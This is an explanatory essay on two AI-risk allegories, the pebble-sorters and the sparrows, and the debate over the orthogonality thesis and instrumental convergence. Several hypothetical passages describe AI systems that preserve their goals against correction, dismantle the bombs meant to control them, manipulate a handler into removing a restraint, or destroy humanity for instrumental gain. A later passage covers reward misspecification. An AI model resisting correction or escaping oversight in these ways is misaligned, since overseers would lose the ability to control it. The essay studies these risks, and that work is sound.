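# The Pebble-Sorters and the Sparrows: Two Allegories of AI Risk and Their Critics

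## What are the two stories, and what were they written to teach?

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* and *The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows* are short allegories about artificial intelligence. Their characters and events stand for the attempt to build a machine more intelligent than its builders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, wrote the pebble story in 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, placed the sparrow fable at the front of his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes both men as prominent researchers of a period when people modelled AI systems as rational agents, which choose whichever action has the best expected result, and asked what might go wrong once such agents acted in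 the real world.

Yudkowsky's story describes a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members cannot explain what makes a size correct, though a reader may notice that the correct sizes are the prime numbers. They are about to build self-improving AI, and most of them see no danger in it because they assume that a mind far cleverer than theirs would easily recognise the correct heaps.

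Yudkowsky published the story on 10 August 2008 as part of his *Metaethics Sequence*, a series of blog posts on what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. He therefore wrote it for an argument about morality at least as much as for one about machines, and readers have drawn both kinds of lesson from it. *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a later notice inviting readers to reread the posts, summarizes the story without mentioning AI, as a parable about a society that does not understand its own values. One commenter on the original post instead saw a warning to engineers, suggesting that anyone who believes in an objective morality may wrongly expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to find it, and so may not bother to build good goals in.

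Yudkowsky's own view combines these lessons, and the wiki entry *Metaethics* sets it out in standard philosophical terms. He thinks moral sentences can be true or false, but he does not think every possible mind would be moved by the true ones. This differs from moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture, species or person, and he has denied being a relativist.

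Bostrom's fable has a simpler plot. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant, imagining the leisure they will have once an owl helps with the nests and defends them. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests that they first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom stops there, saying that nobody knows how the story ends, but he clearly sides with Scronkfinkle, to whom he dedicated the book. The lesson is that we should learn to control something powerful before we acquire it.

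### Intelligence, goals and control

The owl stands for superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Taming it stands for the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend. Much of Bostrom's book is about why that would be difficult. Most goals, once written as code, have consequences that the programmer did not foresee and would not want.

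"Intelligence" has a narrow sense in this literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't include good judgement about which ends to have. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes regard such a person as irrational, but economists generally do not, so long as the person keeps their desires in a consistent order and acts on them. Bostrom's usage is close to the economists' but adds great skill at getting what one wants, so a grass-counter could be superintelligent in his sense.

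One could also define intelligence so that it requires reasonable aims. Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the label makes no practical difference, because a machine able to enclose a star in power-collecting structures would have the same effect on the world whether or not people called it intelligent.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The pebble-sorters' philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort more pebbles, so sorting is their final goal and eating is an instrumental one. Yudkowsky often writes "terminal" for "final". Stuart Armstrong deliberately writes "final goals" instead of "ethics" in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a longer defence of Bostrom's position, because anyone who speaks of a machine's ethics is already picturing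 it as a kind of person.

Instrumental goals matter to the argument because they are easier to predict than final goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an AI to a driver, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them need to refuel. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own reasoning, and acquiring technology and resources. He illustrates how an odd final goal can be dangerous without being hostile by imagining a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more decimals, but its behaviour would change as soon as it expected more decimals from destroying the human species.

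### Could exist, or will probably exist?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in the 2012 paper, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined "in principle" with "more or less any final goal". The term comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

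People use this thesis to support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with a strange goal could exist. The likelihood claim is that the methods people actually use to build machines will probably give them goals that humans would reject. The possibility claim does not establish the likelihood claim, which also requires evidence about which goals those methods tend to produce.

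Bostrom's definition supports only the possibility claim. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or a humane one. Yudkowsky is just as explicit that the thesis is about the space of possible designs, and says that at least one agent of the relevant kind exists in it. That space contains kind machines as well as the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Yudkowsky draws a hopeful consequence, that engineers can in principle build a nice AI, and a worrying one, that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

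His page also separates a "weak" from a "strong" form of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that the only difficulty in its thinking is the difficulty of making paperclips. Despite the names, both forms are claims only about what could exist. Someone could accept the strong form and still think that a paperclip maximizer will never leave the laboratory.

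The likelihood claim needs premises about how people make these machines. Yudkowsky and Soares make this step explicit in *Instrumental Convergence*, where they first state what a superintelligence could pursue "in principle" and then assert that "in practice" current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Bostrom takes a smaller step of the same kind when he writes that a machine devoted to the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering that the two-axis graph does not support.

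Recent critics have attacked both the orthogonality thesis and the forecasts people base on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, an assumption the paper identifies with the thesis. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is inherently laden with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a sound observation about organisms, but it shows only that their intelligence came with some values, not that a machine's would come with humane ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the claim, which it calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue their values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It finds serious obstacles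 to both an informal argument for that claim and a leading mathematical one. If the criticism is right, it weakens the case for expecting disaster. It does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out a modest position in between. Great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as concern for human welfare or a dislike of power. So if agents with most possible goals tend by default to seek power, the makers of a new system should not be *extremely* confident before releasing it that it will be an exception. This claim is weaker than a prediction that the system will seek power, and much easier to defend.

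### How the stories connect

Scronkfinkle's worry depends, in one sense, on the lesson of the pebble story, that great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If it did, an owl strong and clever enough to overwhelm the flock would also be wise enough to treat it well, and Scronkfinkle's research would only take time from the search for an egg. The pebble-sorters reason the same way about their AI. They think a mind that favours heaps of 8 would be too stupid to threaten anyone, so they see no need for precautions. A reader who rejects this reasoning has one less excuse for ignoring Scronkfinkle.

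The sparrow fable gives no argument that the owl is dangerous, and does not seem to need one, since every reader knows what owls eat. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent machines, and whether they would be dangerous is in dispute. The pebble story addresses part of that dispute by attacking the assumption that a clever machine must be a good one. Showing that a machine would be dangerous would also require establishing something like the likelihood claim.

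Scronkfinkle's worry does not require the whole orthogonality thesis either. The thesis covers nearly every goal, however bizarre, but the sparrows are in trouble if even one goal that is bad for them can go with great power. Proving that no superintelligence could care about paperclips would not make the flock safer unless the proof also ruled out every other goal that harms them. Nor does the worry require certainty that the thesis is true. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* has some sympathy for the main philosophical objection to the thesis, that true moral beliefs would motivate any mind that held them. It still concludes that people should for now proceed "as if" the thesis were true, because the question is unsettled and the possible losses are so large.

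The pebble story does not settle how or when the sparrows should try to tame an owl. Two people can accept everything in it and still disagree about whether work on taming should wait until there is an owl to study or whether that would be too late. They disagree about how much anyone can learn in advance, how quickly the owl will grow, and what the flock gives up by waiting.

### Arguing by means of a story

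A storyteller can put a piece of reasoning in an unfamiliar setting, so that a reader who would normally accept it notices what is wrong with it, although an invented case is not evidence of how often something happens. Hardly anyone is tempted by the pebble-sorters' slogan that smarter minds make smarter heaps. A reader who believes that smarter minds have better morals must then either find a relevant difference between the cases or give up the inference, which is why critics of the story spend so much effort looking for differences.

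One commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that a people with computers ought to have noticed the prime numbers, and that this spoiled the illusion. Another replied that the story is a thought experiment and needs to be no more plausible than the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley can be diverted so that it kills one person instead of several. That is a fair defense of the pebble-sorters' arithmetic. It would be a poor defense of using the story to predict what real machines will do, because the prediction would depend on whether such a machine is plausible. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* makes the related argument that although one can easily imagine a being that reasons perfectly in every domain except that it thinks evolution is false, one should still expect a real AI with general reasoning ability to accept evolution. The sparrow fable can be tested differently,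 since it doesn't involve a hidden flaw in anyone's logic. Its force depends on whether the people now building AI really are in the flock's position, with an owl that will grow up and a method of taming it that they could work out beforehand.

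## How does the pebble-sorting story make its case?

The pebble-sorters fail to see the flaw in their reasoning largely because they cannot state the rule they live by. At the start of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky gives them a passion for building correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones, but none of them can justify it or remember where it came from. The narrator wonders whether it arose through runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and a preference for mates with that trait reinforce each other over generations, or whether more powerful minds made the species as a work of art and then abandoned it. Either origin would explain why the sorters care about heaps without giving anyone else a reason to care.

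### The arithmetic of the heaps

Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story, and leaves the reader to work out the rule from the numbers. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Seven pebbles, for example, can only be arranged in a single line, whereas eight can also form two rows of four. Every size the sorters settle on is prime, from the 23 and 29 of their early days to the 101 and 103 that their modern optimists admire. Every size they come to reject is a product of smaller numbers.

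Three thousand years before the story's present, the Great Leader Biko built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers copied it. He was wrong, because 91 = 7 × 13. The mistake is easy to make because 91 passes the quick tests for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 that many people learn at school. The sorters took centuries to correct him and did so without a proof. As the power of Biko's followers faded, the smartest and best-educated sorters gradually came to feel that 91 was incorrect. With some regret, they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original, which was made of gemstones of different types and colours. The argument against 91 that survives in the story's present is the exclamation "But… 13!", which makes sense only to someone who notices that 13 is a factor of 91.

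The Great War of 1957 is named after the size of the heap that two countries fought over. It involved the first use of nuclear weapons on the planet. The war ended when a philosopher called At'gra'len'ley set a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. This completely refuted the case for the heap, because 19 × 103 = 1957. In the original post, the philosopher's own country reluctantly gives way. In the later book text of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, the other country concedes, which makes better sense, since a country would need persuading only if it had been in favour of the heaps.

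Two small heaps could end a war because this kind of argument is much easier to check than to find. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 19 times 103 is 1957. Finding those factors by trial division means trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 before reaching 19, and the sorters do not know to look for factors. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* made this point and added that testing whether a number is prime, without having to name its factors, falls between multiplying and factoring in difficulty. Another commenter suggested that the sorters' abilities must lie somewhere between multiplying and testing for primes. That would explain quite well why they are reliable about small heaps, quarrel about large ones, and recognise a good argument when they are shown one.

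Yudkowsky thinks moral argument among humans works in a similar way. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a follow-up he posted the same day, he says one source of moral error is failing to consider arguments that are valid but hard to find. He also explains how people could be wrong about their own values, since someone can have a short, exact description of a process without knowing what it will produce. His example is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Before it halts, a machine with only six states can write a number of 1s that takes 1,440 digits to express, and nobody would guess this from reading its instructions. He takes a person's morality to be something like the instructions, and the person's opinions to be fallible reports of the result. On this view, Biko was mistaken about 91 by a standard that was already his own.

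Nothing in the story suggests that a sorter ever discovers the rule. One commenter under the original post pointed out that with the rule, the sorters could have judged enormous heaps instead of fighting over them, and could have programmed it into their AI. Another suspected that many sorters, on learning it, would feel their civilization had lost its foundation. A third replied that they would be delighted, because they live to build correct heaps and not to puzzle over which heaps are correct. The third reading fits the story better, although the sorters might also enjoy the puzzle, as humans do.

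### The Heap Relativists

After the war, countries become reluctant to endorse or condemn any large heap. Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, go further and deny that there has ever been progress in pebble-sorting. They think opinions have drifted at random, and that this looks like progress only because sorters in each age condemn past ages unlike their own. They cite the quarrels over large heaps as proof that nothing makes even 91 really incorrect, and they regard "13!" as one more convention. They also claim that their philosophy might prevent another Great War. Most sorters consider it a philosophy of despair.

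A reader who has spotted the primes knows that the Relativists are wrong about this history. If the sorters shared a rule that became harder to apply as the numbers grew, we would expect them to quarrel over large heaps. Random drift of opinion would be very unlikely to produce a list of approved sizes that were all prime, especially when nobody involved had heard of primes. But Yudkowsky gave the reader this advantage by choosing the rule himself. People who argue about moral progress on Earth have no such list to consult, and one commenter objected that human moral disagreements may have no shared rule underneath them.

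### What the sorters find reassuring

The sorters are close to building AI that can improve itself. They combine many algorithms haphazardly on powerful machines and wait for intelligence to appear, which represents building a mind without understanding how to give it a particular goal. Most of them are untroubled because they believe a sufficiently powerful mind would immediately see which heaps are correct. People make the same argument about AI when they say that a superintelligence would surely know right from wrong, or that nothing so clever could pursue something as pointless as making paperclips.

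The sorters are oddly confident that any clever mind would recognize an incorrect heap, given that they themselves needed centuries to recognize that 91 is incorrect and a nuclear war to recognize that 1957 is. They can tell at a glance that 8 is wrong, and they take this obviousness to be a feature of the heap, when much of it comes from how they themselves are made. Human readers can see this from their own reaction, because once somebody has pointed out the primes, they can sort small heaps into correct and incorrect as quickly as any sorter, yet they feel no urge to scatter a heap of 8.

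The sorters also argue that a mind that favoured heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous, but they call it stupid only because its aims seem senseless to them. They would be right if it reasoned badly, since its plans would fail and others could easily outwit it. A machine that excelled at engineering, forecasting and negotiation would still build its heaps of 8. Humans make the same mistake when they call a goal idiotic and conclude that nothing competent could have it.

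A more sophisticated reassurance is that a superintelligence would correct a mistaken goal. The sorters imagine that Biko, in his primitive era, had built a self-improving AI and told it to create as many heaps of 91 as possible. They say that once it became smart enough, it would surely see that this goal was incorrect and, since it could modify its own source code, replace it with a more reasonable one, such as building heaps of 101 or 103. The human version of this argument is that a machine with a silly goal would eventually notice and choose a better one.

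In the sorters' example, the machine is an expected utility maximizer. It uses a utility function to score each possible outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest average score, given how likely it thinks each outcome is. Suppose that Biko's machine has 9,191 pebbles and scores one point for every heap of 91. If it keeps its goal, it can build 101 heaps of 91 and score 101 points. If it rewrites its goal to favour heaps of 101, it will build 91 of those and no heaps of 91. Because the machine makes this choice before any rewrite, it judges the change by its current goal, under which the change scores zero. It therefore keeps its goal. Greater intelligence would help it foresee this more clearly, but would give it no reason to mind that 91 = 7 × 13.

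The sorters' expectation would be reasonable if Biko had built a different machine. Suppose he had somehow given it the goal of making correct heaps, in whatever sense the sorters mean "correct", along with the belief that 91 was a correct size. As it learned more arithmetic and studied the sorters' judgements, it would discover that the belief was false and stop building heaps of 91, without any change in its goal. People often improve in this way. A doctor who wants to cure patients, for example, gives up a treatment after learning that it harms them. But Biko had no way of writing "correct" into a program. He could only have put in the number he believed in, and the machine would then have skilfully repeated his mistake for as long as it lasted. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky remarks how simple it would be to make a Friendly AI, his term for one that is safe and benevolent, if there were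 no moral error, disagreement or progress, which suggests why he found this sort of case important.

This example assumes that a machine has a single fixed utility function governing everything it does, including changes to itself, and real machines may not have one. A machine with vaguer or conflicting goals might well change them as it learned, but nothing guarantees that the changes would bring it closer to what its makers wanted. The only reason the sorters give for thinking they would is that the right answer is obvious to them.

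The sorters' last reassurance is that richer, smarter and better-educated civilizations have tended to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. Their closest evolutionary relatives, the Pebpanzees, build heaps of only 2 or 3, with an occasional foolish 9, and fish build no heaps. "Why would that trend break?" the sorters ask. People reason in much the same way when they say that humans have better morals than chimpanzees, that modern societies have better morals than ancient ones, and that a superintelligence should therefore have better morals than humans.

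The observations are accurate, but they come from a very narrow sample. Every civilization in the sorters' history consists of sorters, and the Pebpanzees are their relatives and seem to share some of the passion. Among creatures who already want correct heaps, the cleverer ones build better heaps because intelligence makes them better at getting what they want. The trend is therefore weak evidence about a mind without the passion. To test their claim, the sorters would need to meet an intelligent species with an unrelated history, such as the story's human readers. The trend would be better evidence if the sorters were building their machine in a way that passed on their passion, but assembling algorithms at random doesn't do that. A commenter predicted that if the sorters told their machine to do whatever seemed right to it, it would probably sit inert or fail spectacularly, and that it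 would start on the primes only if a machine built by humans and told the same thing would do so too.

People outside the story had long doubted that a capable mind must be a good one. Muehlhauser and Helm open an essay on self-improving AI with a remark, which they credit to Theodore Roosevelt, that educating someone in mind but not in morals produces a menace to society. They then report that many researchers worry such an AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, which could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. The person in Roosevelt's remark still has some ordinary human feelings that a moral education could work on, but the pebble-sorters' machine need not have any.

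### Fact, discovery and motive

The sorters confuse three questions that a reader can separate: whether there is a fact about which heaps are correct, whether a clever mind would discover it, and whether a clever mind would care. Most of the sorters believe there is such a fact and conclude directly that a superintelligence would build correct heaps, without asking what would make it want to.

The sorters can be right or wrong about which heaps are correct. Yudkowsky holds that two parties can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be wrong. The countries that fought over 1957 met both conditions. They meant the same thing by "correct", although neither could define it, and the side that favoured 1957 was mistaken. By contrast, Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do not disagree when they act differently, because they are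 simply pursuing different things. Similarly, a machine that prefers heaps of 8 could accept that 8 is not prime and keep building them, because it has made no mistake about heaps that a better argument could correct.

This is why Yudkowsky can believe in moral facts and still expect that some minds would ignore them. In a discussion under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), which he had posted the day before the pebble story, he called his account of morality "real and objective, just not universal". He argued that whether someone has dragged a child off the train tracks does not depend on what anyone believes or feels, and that this is the kind of thing he means by "good". Another participant replied that he had only written down his own feelings and claimed objectivity for them. That is a serious objection to his view of human morality, but it would not show that a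 heap of 91 is correct.

A clever mind would also very likely discover that the sorters are talking about prime numbers. A commenter called Unknown made this point against the story soon after it appeared, arguing that a superintelligent AI would easily see this even if the sorters did not. If they had programmed it to make "correct" heaps, Unknown said, it would never make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. Unknown concluded that anyone who builds an AI able to communicate with human beings will give it a similar morality without even trying.

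A participant in the later rerun thread accepted most of this but argued that it should give the sorters little comfort. He imagined them debating whether to switch on their AI. An elder says it will certainly make correct heaps because correctness is so easy to see, and a critic asks how he knows. A human then offers a better reason: prime numbers are such a basic pattern that a mind powerful enough to be useful could hardly miss them, so the AI will probably build prime heaps. The critic asks what prime numbers are. The elder's prediction might come true, but he has no good grounds for it, and the participant thought that humans who trust a machine to find the true morality are in the same position. Even the human with the better argument was only fairly sure, and that was about a rule that fits in one sentence. Any rule behind human moral judgements is presumably far longer and harder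 to be sure about.

The heap rule is simple, which makes the story easier on the optimists than real life would be. Even if an AI could easily discover the rule, the optimists would still need to explain why it would follow it. Another commenter raised this with Unknown, who was clever enough to tell that a heap of 8 was incorrect but presumably would not spend a lifetime sorting pebbles into prime-numbered piles. The commenter asked how the sorters could be sure that they would not get an AI like Unknown, and added that the usual worry is not that a superintelligent AI "won't know what we want", but that it might not care.

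This reply is the core of the story's argument. The reader is an intelligent being who knows which heaps are correct, possibly better than any sorter does, and has no desire to build them. This one example refutes the claim that any mind clever enough to find the rule would follow it. A reader might still object that moral truths, unlike facts about pebbles, would motivate any mind that understood them.

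Unknown's condition, that the sorters program their AI to make correct heaps, assumes that they have already given it the right motive. If they knew how to do that, the AI could work out which large heaps are correct, and they could stop arguing about them. One commenter wrote a sequel in which they succeed. A brilliant young researcher works out the surprisingly simple computation behind the sorters' own judgements and builds an AI that carries it out exactly as intended. The sequel ends with the last surviving Heap Relativist looking around at what used to be his species as the AI starts to convert his body into part of a pile of 300,007 pebbles. The sorters value correct heaps above everything and might have approved of this outcome, so the researcher has arguably solved the problem, but an AI that faithfully serves its makers' values is only as good as those values.

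### The right warning for a doubtful reason

Only the Heap Relativists in the story warn against the AI project. They say that because AIs do not belong to the species *Pebblesorter sapiens*, they may form their own culture with entirely different ideas about heaps, and might decide, for instance, that 8 is a correct size. Their warning is good advice, because the machine might build heaps that the sorters would hate, and the sorters have no way to prevent it.

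The Relativists argue that the AI could go its own way because no heap is really correct, so the machine would be "no righter or wronger" than its makers. But the danger does not depend on whether heaps can be correct. Even if the sorters had a complete theory of prime numbers and the Relativists had conceded, a machine without the sorters' motive would still have no reason to build their heaps. For their conclusion, the Relativists needed only the claim that the AI might not care about being right.

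Most sorters find relativism absurd, so this bad reason leads them to dismiss the warning too. They ought to be more worried than the Relativists, who would see a world full of heaps of 8 as a breach of local custom. For a sorter who believes that heaps can really be incorrect, it would be the worst thing that could happen. No one in the story holds that there are correct heaps, that they matter enormously, and that a machine might build the wrong ones with perfect competence, though someone could consistently believe all three. This is close to Yudkowsky's own position on human morality.

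Both parties also assume that the machine will care about heaps. The optimists expect it to build heaps of 101 and the Relativists fear that it will build heaps of 8, as if it were a foreign country with its own school of pebble-sorting. But the machine might have no opinion about heaps, and might use the pebbles for gravel. People who debate whether an AI would share our moral views can make the same mistake by assuming that it would have any.

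The Relativists plan to attach a bomb to every computer so that they can force an AI that believes in 8 to build heaps of 7 instead. The threat would give the AI a reason to obey, because it could not build any heaps of 8 after an explosion. But its goal would still be heaps of 8, so it would have an equally good reason to get rid of the bombs. A commenter under the original post proposed something similar, saying that a ring through the nose lets a child lead a bull around a stockyard, and that the only real concern is who holds the ring. Another replied that this would work only until someone built a self-modifying, superintelligent bull, which would first become smart enough to persuade its handler to pass the ring to somebody it could trick into taking it off.

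## Does the story show that a very intelligent machine could want anything at all?

The commenter Unknown, who could tell which heaps were correct but had no wish to build any, shows that a mind can understand what other creatures value without valuing it too. The example does not rule out a narrower claim about morality. A human can ignore a heap of 8 because nothing seems wrong with it apart from the sorters' dislike. If some acts are really wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them, a mind that understood why might find them harder to ignore. Unknown's comment under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* went on to offer a wager of this kind. If anything truly matters, the AI will find it, and if nothing does, it does not matter if the AI turns everyone into paperclips. Unknown's wager implies that nobody needs to take special care over the AI's goals in either case.

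People lock their doors without deciding whether burglary is objectively wrong, and they could take precautions against a paperclip-making AI for the same reason. The wager also omits the case in which something does matter and the AI discovers what it is but pursues something else. The story cannot settle whether that case is possible, since Biko's machine keeps making heaps of 91 because Yudkowsky described it as an expected utility maximizer with that goal. A critic can accept everything that follows from this description and still doubt that a machine built that way could be a superintelligence.

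### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a similar doubt about the whole case for AI risk. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which they shorten to the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these premises are meant to show that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

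Müller and Cannon say the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, which can make the argument fail even if all its premises are true. In the premise about control, intelligence is general, and humans lose control because the machine far exceeds them in virtually every field. In the orthogonality thesis it is instrumental, which is Bostrom's narrow sense of skill at reaching whatever goal one has. But a mind that matched humans at everything would also match them at asking whether its goals were worth pursuing.

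The argument would work if both premises were true under a single meaning of "intelligence", so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn. If the word means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis covers minds that can do what people do, including reflecting on their goals, sometimes revising them, and acting on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why. A defender of the thesis might say that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect like this, would never bother, would reflect without revising its goals, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon reject all four replies because humans sometimes go through every step.

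Now suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would help it to win. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer, unlike AlphaZero, can treat its problem as extending beyond the chessboard.

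They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine would need something like the general's intelligence to endanger humanity. If it can rethink its problem in that way, they ask, why wouldn't it also question whether its final goal was good?

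Müller and Cannon describe AlphaGo+++, an imagined and massively improved Go program. People who fear AI expect such a program to think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

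The case for AI risk does not require such a line, which would be arbitrary. Defenders of the thesis need only the claim that a mind can have a thought without being moved by it. The general is also a less helpful example than she first appears. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, and nothing in her skill as a commander would make her ask whether her side deserved to win. If the question occurs to her, it is because she is also a human who cares about other things.

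The appeal to human experience also has a gap. Müller and Cannon's objection is serious because, if they are right, the possibility claim fails for every machine clever enough to be a threat. But to defeat the claim, they would have to show that a general intelligence must abandon a bad goal. The fact that people sometimes reconsider their goals shows only that it can, and plenty of able people reconsider a bad goal and keep it.

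Müller and Cannon then consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its own goals. They reply that anyone who assumes this must admit that human extinction is a "risk" only in their own ethics, and that people with different ethics could not discuss the matter. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this a straw man. He is highly skeptical of moral realism, yet reports discussing the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

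The other assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon say that this would need a separate argument, and they wonder whether a superintelligence without motivation would be a threat. A machine that wanted nothing would probably do nothing, but one that lacked only *moral* motivation could still want very much to make paperclips. They treat this assumption as a replacement for the orthogonality thesis, though it looks more like one way the thesis could be true.

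### Able to change, with no reason to

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung uses the same distinction to reply to Müller and Cannon. He argues that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and does not imply that intelligence and moral reasoning are independent. A superintelligence might answer the question of what one ought to do better than anyone ever has, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only paperclips. It could probably reconsider its goal too but, like Biko's machine, it would usually have no reason to change it. In a shorter article about the same paper, Dung compares such a machine to a footballer who wants his team to win, and who might join the other side if he stopped wanting that.

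Häggström reaches the same conclusion and examines in more detail the list of thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly cannot have. He says that an accessible thought might be one that the machine can consider, or one that it can also conclude is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but it would not reach every conclusion that a human can, because intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs. A very intelligent machine would be less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

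One of the supposedly missing thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the Go program's goal of winning games, the thought is false and the program is right to reject it. If it means total pleasure minus suffering, the thought may well be true, and the program can accept it. Häggström expects it to answer, in effect, "Yes, but so what".

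He does think that such a machine might change its final goal in special circumstances. In his example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its source code. It threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer rewrites its goal to favour ecosystems. In return, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it becomes an environmentalist. It revises its final goal after careful reflection, as Müller and Cannon say a general intelligence could, but it does so only for the sake of paperclips.

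The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not recognise that preserving ecosystems is the better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until a worthier project turned up. This answer is less persuasive than the rest of his case, because it makes it true by definition that the machine keeps its goal. He admits that the answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

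Humans are an awkward example for Häggström and Dung, since people do seem to revise what they want most. Häggström suggests that people may be confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out one aim after another and are easily influenced. Dung suggests that humans' final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. That seems doubtful, because hunger strikers override the drive for food for something they care about more. Dung's better suggestion is that even if reasoning does shape the final goals of humans, it may not shape those of machines, whose makers can fix a goal by a separate process.

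In February 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong raised a similar doubt in *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, asking whether a sentient being could have a single, unchanging goal. Other users left the question largely unanswered. It may be a good question about sentient beings, but a machine could be extremely capable without being sentient, so the possibility claim does not depend on the answer.

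Dung finds some positive evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Trainers choose the reward function, which determines what earns points. Dung says they can train a system to excel at earning points under nearly any reward function, and that even large, sophisticated models can learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score. When trainers specify the reward badly, a system may competently pursue the wrong thing, such as moving in circles indefinitely because that earns points. This looks very like the independence of goals and ability that the orthogonality thesis describes.

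The evidence is better for skill at games than for superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether trainers could use just any reward to teach a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He also notes that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained by other methods. And a system trained to earn points may not want points, just as people don't all want as many children as possible, even though evolution shaped them to have descendants. Still, anyone who thinks that high ability rules out strange goals has to explain why the two go together so easily in existing systems.

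### Moral truths and mathematical truths

A moral realist can make this objection without relying on how humans or current machines behave. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there are no married bachelors, neither of which can be learned by observation alone. The realist argues that if the machine could discover these truths by reasoning, it should also be able to discover moral truths, such as that suffering is bad and that making paperclips achieves little. To miss them, its general ability to reason would have to fail in exactly one subject.

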